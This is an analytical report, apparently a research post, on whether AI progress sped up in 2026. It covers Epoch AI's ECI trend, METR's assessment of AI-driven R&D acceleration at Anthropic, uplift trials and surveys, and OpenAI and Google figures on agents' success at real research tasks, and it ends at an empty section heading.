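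Epoch AI finds that the scores of released reasoning models have risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. That line includes models from the first half of 2026, so it may already reflect part of a speed-up. The table therefore compares the best models released since December 2025 with a line fitted only to the nine models that set records up to then, which rises by 13.1 points a year. The two autumn scores come from Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of Anthropic's strongest public model.

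| Model | Date in 2026 | ECI | Old line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 156.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 157.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0 | +2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 160.7 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | late October | 169.8 | 165.7 | +4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | mid-November | 173.4 | 166.3 | +7.1 |

Opus 4.6 isn't in the table because it didn't set a record on the ECI. It scored 155.0, about a point below the line, although it had doubled the record on METR's chart.

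The gaps grow over time, as they would if the slope had changed, rather than scattering around zero or jumping in spring and then staying constant. But the evidence was weak until the autumn. With data up to Fable 5, splitting the record at GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, gives 12.8 points a year before the split and 18.2 after it. Splitting at GPT-5.2 Pro, two months later, gives 14.8 before and 15.0 after, which is almost no speed-up. With Fable 5.2 included, the later pace is 20 or 21 points a year for either split, or 1.3 to 1.6 times the earlier pace.

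Epoch AI's own forecast makes a speed-up less certain. For 12 November it gives a central value of 168.0 and a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1, which puts Fable 5.2 just inside the interval. Fable 5.2 is 5.4 points above the trend line, while none of the 13 models used to make the forecast was more than 2.2 points from it. The interval is wider than those 13 models' distances from the line suggest, partly because it also allows for errors in the scores, which could stretch the top of the scale for all the newest models together.

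Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. Between two published versions, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3. A shift of that size could move Fable 5.2 outside the interval or further inside it. The released models therefore suggest a moderately faster rate of progress since late 2025, but much of the evidence comes from a single model.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, also ranks Fable 5.2 first. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it passed Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65. Artificial Analysis (2026) then placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and found only a small gain from Gemini 4 Carbon to its successor, Gemini 4 Neon.

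These rankings are useful, but the scores are a poor guide to pace because the index keeps changing. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, the company published three versions of the index within about a week in September. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the first, 57 on the second and 53 on the third. Depending on which of these is compared with Fable 5.2's 65, the change in Anthropic's models over two months could appear to be anything from a one-point drop to a 12-point gain.

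The new versions also changed the score gaps between models. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis reported that it scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the third September version, the gap was 6 points.

### Explanations for the high points

Noise explains Opus 4.6's high estimate fairly well. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate, then about 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20. The ECI, which is built on many more questions, doesn't show a jump, as we'd expect if the high estimate was mostly luck. Noise explains the overall trend less well. METR's much longer replacement tasks could have brought the best time horizons back down, but by November agents were finishing tasks that take a person a week.

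An unusually large training run would produce a one-off jump, and the model would probably be expensive to use. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which Todd took as a sign that it was about five times larger. Anthropic's cheaper Opus models also stayed behind at first. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored 155.9 on the ECI, well below the line.

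If that were the full explanation, progress should then have returned to its old pace. Instead, Opus 5 came within a point of Fable 5 six weeks after Fable 5's release. Fable 5.2 then added 11 points in five months, and Zvi notes that it was considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. A large training run may well have helped Mythos, but it doesn't explain the progress made in the autumn.

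Anthropic was also catching up. Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on the ECI in November 2025, 3 points below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six days earlier. From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, Anthropic's best public score rose by 23 points a year, while the industry record rose by 17 points a year over nearly the same period.

It caught up partly in mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Opus 4.5 had solved less than 10% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath and that Fable 5 solved 88%. Infobae reports METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which also fits this account.

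Catching up explains why Mythos stood out more on Anthropic's chart than on the industry's. It also implies that Anthropic would slow to the industry's pace once it reached the front. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 was 3.6 points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which was itself above the old line.

Progress can also feel faster when releases come more often, even if each one improves less. Google's move from Carbon to Neon looks like one of these smaller steps, with a small gain in score and a cost per task about 17% lower. But the record-setting models on the ECI don't fit this pattern well. Up to GPT-5 Pro, a new record came every 65 days on average and added 2.3 points. From then until Fable 5, one came every 41 days on average and added 2.0 points.

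If a company shortened the wait between training and release, its public models' scores would rise once, without any faster underlying progress. At the old pace of 14 points a year, cutting the wait by three months would add about 3.5 points, more than half of Fable 5.2's lead over Epoch AI's forecast. If this explains the lead, it should stop growing, so the next few releases will test the explanation.

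Developers can also tune models to particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI accepts that this can inflate some ECI scores. To limit the effect, it runs its own evaluations, uses independent leaderboards that publish results whether favorable or not, and requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune more aggressively. That would affect the gap between open and closed models more than the record score, because closed models hold the record.

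A model tuned to familiar tests should gain a lot on those tests and little on new or hidden ones. Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over its September versions, and Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra disappeared. Fable 5.1 may have been better tuned to the public tests. However, the company also changed which skills the index covered at the same time, and the new tests included command-line work, where Astra is stronger.

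Fable 5.2's results are mixed as well. It scored 75% on a set of scientific command-line tasks, up from Opus 5.5's 59%, but 86% on ProgramBench, a programming test, down from 91%. Opus 5.5 also stayed ahead on two benchmarks where a judge rates the finished work. But Fable 5.2 improved at controlling robots even on tasks that Anthropic says it never trained the model for, which would not be expected from tuning. Tuning may have inflated the autumn scores somewhat, but there is no good estimate of how much.

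### Why unreleased models can give a different answer

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has become 1.9 times as fast relies on unreleased models. Public models can give a lower figure even if both measurements are right. The simplest reason is that a change of pace inside a company becomes visible to the public only when the company releases the models. If a company's pace doubled in July and it releases models four months after training them, public models would not show the change before November.

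The delay can also change. Suppose a company's delay grows from two months to five over a year, perhaps because stronger models need more safety work. Its public models cover only nine months of internal progress in those twelve months, so the public pace is three quarters of the internal pace. A shrinking delay makes public progress look faster than internal progress.

Safeguards can hold down public scores too. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, some requests to Fable 5 triggered a safety filter, and the older Opus 4.8 could then answer in its place. This happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests. Fable 5's counterpart, Mythos 5, had no public release and wasn't open to independent testing.

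METR's public chart also leaves out some models. METR publishes a horizon only after a model is public, and it warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. The spring version had no horizon for Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

Nobody outside the companies knows the usual delay, but a few cases give an idea of it. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* covers Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model for general use. Fable 5 came out two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before that, so the full delay was longer. METR's November report covers three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, so the oldest had gone unreleased for more than three months.

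For other models, the date outside testers got access gives a minimum for how long some version existed before release. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Testers may see a different version from the one the public gets, so we can't assume the finished model existed for all seven months.

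Outsiders often assume that companies' internal models are about six months ahead of their public ones, while the recent Anthropic cases suggest a lead of at least two to four months. If progress runs at 14 ECI points a year, a lead of two to six months amounts to 2 to 7 points. At 28 points a year, the same lead amounts to twice as many points, so faster progress widens the gap in ability even if companies release models as promptly as before.

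In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most research happens inside the leading companies, so outsiders struggle to judge how fast progress is accelerating. Partly for that reason, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for its unreleased models with METR.

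## Working out how much AI speeds up its own development

METR used those scores to examine how much Anthropic's pace had changed and why. The cause affects the forecast, because a new training method raises the pace once, while help from AI can keep raising it as the models improve. If AI's help explains why Anthropic's line has been steeper since late 2025, the pace is more likely to keep rising than to stay at its new level.

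The guess could still be wrong, because AI's help might stop growing, or it might speed up everything except a few slow steps that hold back the rest. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself but estimates that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

### From faster coding to faster progress

The claim that AI has made a laboratory twice as fast could mean that its staff write code twice as fast, that they get twice as much research done, or that its models improve twice as fast. A large gain in coding speed usually produces a smaller gain in research output, which METR calls researcher uplift, and an even smaller gain in how fast the models improve.

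Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and the other half on work such as planning experiments and interpreting results. AI makes the coding ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The same work now takes 2 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else, or 22 hours in all, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. In general, if AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of $s$, the overall speed-up is

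$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI does it twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI can't help with the rest, even instant coding only doubles the researcher's speed. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such slow tasks "weak links". In their model of the whole economy, automation makes growth accelerate, but very slowly, because output still depends on the tasks that people do.

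The same arithmetic shows how a laboratory could speed up abruptly. Once AI is ten times as fast at half the work, speeding up that half further adds little. Extending the tenfold speed-up to another 30% of the work roughly doubles the overall speed-up, from 1.8 to 3.6.

Speeding up researchers speeds up model progress by a smaller factor, because a team that designs experiments three times as fast can't run three times as many on the same chips. Todd allowed for this when he converted a 1.6-fold uplift into progress about 1.2 times as fast. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of uplift, his figures imply a power of about 0.4, and doubling the pace would take a nearly sixfold uplift. This relation is only a rough guide, since AI can also get more out of the same chips by picking better experiments or writing more efficient training code.

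### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic's invitation from 12 August to 29 October. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

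METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which Zvi reproduces, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of the company's algorithmic efficiency, and figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive. Its team met often with the two Anthropic researchers who know most about measuring the company's acceleration. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share.

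The clearest public result is the 1.9-fold rise in pace on the AECI since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a plainer version from METR, that Anthropic made about as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This range reflects METR's judgement of all the evidence, whereas the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in the slope of the index.

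The team had not expected a large acceleration. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in other inputs. By the end, most of the METR staff on the project thought such an acceleration had happened, though they still disagreed about the evidence. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

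METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. Anthropic did train with more compute than before, but its compute had been growing steadily every year. Steady growth contributes as much to the pace of progress before October 2025 as after it, so it can't explain the change in pace.

Ruling out compute also means everything else must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. Genewein and colleagues' estimates for the whole field imply that better algorithms supply about 45% of the growth in effective computing power, on a logarithmic scale, and that more and better chips supply the rest. If progress at Anthropic split the same way and the part due to chips kept its old pace, the part due to algorithms would have to run about three times as fast to make the total 1.9 times as fast.

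METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. A pace of 1.9 times the old level is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level. Applying the same share to the ends of METR's wider range gives 1.2 and 2.6 times. Infobae reports that METR warns the 80% figure is very uncertain.

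METR thinks that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, a store of new data or a big research breakthrough might have set off the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted so long.

This history makes the phase harder to identify. The AECI scores show a single bend, in about October 2025. If other causes produced the bend and AI now supplies most of the extra pace, the other causes may have faded about as fast as AI's help grew. Or the pace may have kept rising through the year, with too few models to show it. A fitted slope of 1.9 is roughly an average, so a pace that rose steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate would give about the same result as one that jumped to 1.9 and stayed there. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which favours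 a steady rise over a jump.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant limit in algorithmic progress, computing power for training and for experiments, or data. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of several bottlenecks changed more than once as Anthropic supplied more detail. Those changes make it likely that METR still hasn't seen all the relevant data.

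Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions, say that they depended on hidden material and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. The public can therefore see the AECI scores behind the 1.9, but has to take the 80% largely on trust. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

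### Doubts about the index, the baseline and the inputs

The speed-up may be limited to the easily marked tasks that the AECI covers. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the speed-up may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. This matters more for AI research than for most uses of AI, because choosing which idea to pursue is messy work. If a model improves only on well-specified tasks, the bottleneck formula's $s$ (the speed-up on work that AI already does) rises but $f$ (the share of work that AI can do) stays the same, so the gains would eventually run out.

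Some evidence suggests that AI still can't do a large share of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that so far it can't, based on early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of the question.

The ratio would also be inflated if progress was unusually slow in the earlier period, which METR thinks is possible. Anthropic put its earlier pace at about 15.5 points a year. If it would have gained 19 points a year in more typical conditions, the recent pace would be about 1.55 times the normal one instead of 1.9. Progress would still have sped up, but part of the measured increase would be a return to the normal pace.

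The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growing inputs explain much of the gain. METR's result on training compute doesn't refute this, because a laboratory can also spend more on experiments, staff and data.

Spending on agents is especially hard to classify. If Anthropic runs ten times as many copies of Claude on its research as it did a year ago, the result counts as AI helping to build AI, but part of it comes from a bigger budget rather than a better model. The difference affects the forecast because spending on agents can grow faster than the rest of the budget only while it is a small share of the total, whereas better models could keep raising what each agent contributes. METR saw how this spending had changed over time, but the published report doesn't let readers separate the two effects.

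METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. It notes in its summary that the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the real-world impact of Anthropic's models. Further automation of research could raise the pace again soon, which an estimate based on the past year would miss.

### Anthropic's threshold and its reply

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

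In August 2026 Anthropic said in its risk report that research was significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Anthropic was less sure of this than before, because its models had begun to saturate its most concrete tests. KSL reports that METR read both the public risk report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic's later estimates were closer to METR's assessment, with a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its system card for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5.

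Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold already. METR's 1.9 can't show this directly, because it compares Anthropic with its own past, while the threshold compares research with and without AI. Other causes account for some of the 1.9, so AI's effect is smaller than that. But staff were already using Claude before October 2025. If it made research 10% faster then, and AI has since raised the pace by a factor of 1.7, the combined effect is almost 1.9. That is so close to the threshold of 2 that errors in either figure could put the company on either side of it.

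Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied to METR on the day the report came out. In his statement, which ETV Bharat prints in full, he agreed with many of the conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because he said the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and publishing them would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including an assessment of its position under its policy.

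If his defence is right and describing the causes would help other companies speed up, then at least some of the causes are methods that those companies could copy or find for themselves. A doubling of pace at Anthropic might therefore be an early sign of one elsewhere, though METR has published no comparable assessment of another company's pace.

### Trials, surveys and code counts

In its assessment, METR infers the cause from the models' scores. Other researchers directly measure how much AI helps people at work.

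The best-known trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts had predicted larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists.

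The slowdown is weak evidence about current agents, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. But the study still shows that people can misjudge the direction of AI's effect on their speed as well as its size. The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were working 0.84 times as fast.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but better tools made the experiment harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, so their time on any single task was hard to measure.

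Even the developers who took part tended to hold back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would cut three of them to 30 minutes and the other seven to 100 minutes. AI would make the developer about 1.5 times as fast across all ten. But if the developer keeps the first three out of the trial to avoid the risk of doing them by hand, the trial will show a speed-up of only 1.2 times. METR therefore treats its estimate as a likely lower bound, and expects the bias to get worse as agents improve.

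Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. In a survey METR published in May 2026, technical workers reported working a median of 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR expects speed to overstate value. One likely reason is that people spend some of the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before. A researcher might ask an agent for ten extra charts that would have taken two days to make by hand, then look at only one. Looking back, the same workers estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

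Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using its best internal model in October 2026 said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

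Taken literally, the figure is hard to believe. By the bottleneck formula, AI can make work 12 times faster overall only if it helps with at least 92% of that work, and at that minimum it would have to do its share instantly. Meetings, reading and waiting for experiments could easily take up more than the remaining 8%. Staff may have been comparing the time they now spend on a task with the time the same output would take by hand. That comparison ignores whether they would have produced the output without AI.

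Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter definition of uplift and applies it to an earlier claim of fourfold gains. Under this definition, a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic wouldn't mind losing all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the company's models were that useful. METR had similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, and criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

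Code output can be measured without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the eightfold rise in code per person that Kwa used to argue for an uplift above two. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts the quantity of code and ignores its quality. Kwa doesn't treat the figure as the productivity gain either, and instead asks how much more research people must be doing if they find it worthwhile to produce eight times as much code.

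A simple version of the argument uses a standard economic model in which research output is $C^{a}N^{1-a}$, where $C$ is the amount of code, $N$ is the amount of other work and $a$ is the share of time spent on coding before AI. In this model, people keep dividing their time in the same proportions when coding gets faster. If coding gets 8 times faster, they produce 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, so the uplift is $8^{a}$.

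| Assumption | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Coding took half of the time | 2.8 times |
| Coding took a third of the time | 2.0 times |
| Coding took a quarter of the time | 1.7 times |
| Coding took half of the time, but half of the new code is worthless | 2.0 times |

In the model, extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every project instead needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half of the time, research and the output of useful code could at most double, but Anthropic's code output rose eightfold. In an intermediate case, where code can replace other work only half as easily as in the simple model (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 instead of 1), the uplift is about 2.7. It stays above 2 however hard the replacement gets.

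The argument is therefore fairly robust to the choice of economic model but much more sensitive to how valuable the code is. A reader of Kwa's post on the forum LessWrong said that when code is easier to write, a team can test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. In that case the eightfold rise is real, but much of the extra code is for ideas that the team would rightly have skipped when code took more work to write. Kwa's assumption that new code is as good and as concise as the old is the hardest to check from outside.

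Using the rough relation from Todd's figures, an uplift of 2 to 2.8 in the second quarter of 2026 would imply that AI was making Anthropic's models improve 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimates put AI's contribution at about 1.7 times by October, after several stronger models. The two results are reasonably consistent for methods with so little in common. An uplift of 12 would imply improvement about 2.7 times as fast, near the top of METR's range.

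*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a November 2026 pilot of a new kind of trial in which nobody has to work without AI. All the participants had the same job, to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

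This is a large gain for two models that Anthropic released only four months apart, but it is smaller than the self-reports suggest. Anthropic's staff said that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity and that Mythos 5, the counterpart of Fable 5, raised it about six times, which would make the newer model about three times as useful. The comparison is loose because the people and the work were different. The pilot also covers only one task, with a result that a computer can time. Agents are strongest on that kind of task, so the difference on a researcher's whole job may well be less than 1.8 times.

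The pilot's design can measure how much each new model adds to people's speed, but not how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. METR could repeat the trial with later models. If models released at similar intervals each made people 1.8 times as fast as the last one did, uplift on this kind of task would be growing exponentially. If the factor shrank towards 1 while the models kept improving on benchmarks, the human part of the job would have become the bottleneck.

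## Checking the benchmark trend against real work

Few jobs at an AI laboratory come with a program that scores the result, so a trend measured on tasks that do may not hold for other work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how often agents finish the tasks their own staff give them. Agents did far worse on these tasks than their benchmark results suggest. It is less clear that agents are also improving more slowly at real work, and the rate of improvement matters more for judging the phase of progress.

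### How a job differs from a benchmark task

A benchmark task might ask an agent to make a data-loading script run twice as fast without changing its output. The instructions contain everything the agent needs, and its success is measured with a timer. At work, the same problem might start with a colleague remarking that this week's training run seems slow. Somebody has to check whether it is, find out which team's change is responsible, and decide whether a fix is worth delaying another job. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and people, and that goals can change along the way. People may not even agree afterwards on whether the result is good.

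Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) links to a finding that project maintainers would reject many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. A maintainer may turn down working code because it is hard to read or duplicates something the project already has.

Missing context also slows the people METR times, because they are new to each task. A researcher who wrote the slow script might fix it in 20 minutes, while a newcomer would spend the first hour reading. An hour on METR's scale and an hour of a specialist's day are therefore different amounts of work, and comparing them directly will make agents look worse at the specialist's job.

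### Why a steady gap matters less

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), argues that even if its horizons were wrong by a factor of 10, agents would still, within a decade, be doing tasks that take people days or weeks. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, which means a delay of 23 months if horizons double every 7 months, or 12 months if they double every 3.6.

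Suppose the benchmark horizon $B$ doubles every $D_B$ months and the horizon on real work $R$ doubles every $D_R$ months. The gap between them after $t$ months is

$$\frac{B(t)}{R(t)} = \frac{B_0}{R_0}\cdot 2^{\,t\left(\frac{1}{D_B}-\frac{1}{D_R}\right)}$$

If the doubling times are equal, the exponent is zero and the gap stays constant. Real work then goes through the same phases as the benchmark on the same dates. If real work has the longer doubling time, the gap grows exponentially, and progress on the benchmark might accelerate without any acceleration in real work.

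### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September 2026. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier reviews research staff's use of coding agents, estimates how long each task would take a person, and looks for evidence of how the task turned out. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths.

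Those successes include tasks on which a researcher stepped in to help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

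The November update, which has the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI changed its method between the two posts, so the January figures and the October ones don't belong on one line.

The November post also breaks down success rates by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the August to October rates for the broad categories. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the rates for answering technical questions and building environments.

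| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

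Agents have the lowest success rate on code for running models, which is fairly easy to test, and do well at communication, which is hard to score automatically. This is some evidence against the idea that agents are good at whatever a computer can check. Task length may be part of the reason, since answering a question usually takes minutes and building a serving system can take weeks. A fair comparison would need success rates for each kind of work on tasks of the same length.

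Google DeepMind published a similar chart with the release of its Gemini Argon model, but the chart covers a single period, so it can't show a growth rate. Anthropic has released less detail. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. All the work Anthropic measured had some human involvement.

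### Naam's case for a widening gap

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* converts the two companies' charts into 80% time horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes for Google. At about five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, the models' ECI scores would imply roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

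Both benchmark horizons are estimates based on a rule of thumb, but the gap doesn't depend much on that rule. In the spring, METR measured an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and even that is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI in the autumn.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real work and benchmarks both double every 3.6 months, agents will reach today's benchmark horizon on real tasks in about 18 months. For Google's 41-fold gap, the delay is 19 months. Naam accepts that exponential growth can quickly close gaps this large, but his stronger claim is that the growth rates differ. He finds that from June to October, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly than predicted by METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress.

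If he is right, the acceleration on benchmarks may have little to do with how soon agents can take over research. So the level and the growth rate each need checking, and they are vulnerable to different errors.

### Is the level really 16 minutes?

Naam's adjustment accounts for tasks that an agent fails for reasons other than lack of ability. METR checks that its tasks are possible, but a busy researcher may give an agent an ambiguous or impossible request. The agent's tools may also break.

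Even a few impossible tasks can greatly lower an 80% horizon. Suppose 10% of tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the possible ones. OpenAI's October rates imply a slope $\beta$ of about 0.66 in METR's formula, close to the 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks. With that slope, the task length at which an agent succeeds 89% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, so an unadjusted figure would be almost three times too low. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%, and a real one would have no 80% horizon.

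The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks. If 10% of tasks are impossible, it is only about 30% too low. Naam says that the uncertainty in his adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. For the level, that is probably right, because a factor of three, though large, is small compared with a factor of 33.

Experts' speed could account for more of the gap. If specialists were ten times as fast as the people METR times, the 33-fold gap would shrink to 3.3-fold, which is under two doublings, or about six months. Google's 41-fold gap would shrink to about fourfold, or seven months. Naam treats the tenfold difference as a known problem and is right that it can't explain the whole gap, but on a logarithmic scale it would explain about two thirds of it.

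The full tenfold correction applies only if OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an expert would take. If it estimates the time for a competent programmer who doesn't know OpenAI's code, its hours are closer to METR's and most of the gap remains. OpenAI describes the measure only as the estimated time a human would take. Nobody timed a person on these tasks, so one scale can't be directly converted to the other.

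Random errors in the classifier's estimates would also make agents look less reliable on short tasks. Some tasks labelled as 15 minutes would really take two hours, so agents would fail more of them, while some labelled as two hours would really take 15 minutes, so agents would pass more of those. The measured curve would therefore be flatter than the true one, and the 80% horizon would be lower.

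Other features of the data make the agents look more capable. Researchers choose what to delegate and are unlikely to give an agent work they expect it to ruin. OpenAI's rates cover only tasks with a recognisable outcome, which probably leaves out some of the vaguest work. Real work as a whole may therefore be harder for agents than the work in the sample. The gap in level is real, but estimates of its size from a few-fold to well over 33-fold seem defensible, depending on whose hours and which work one counts.

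### Is the gap growing?

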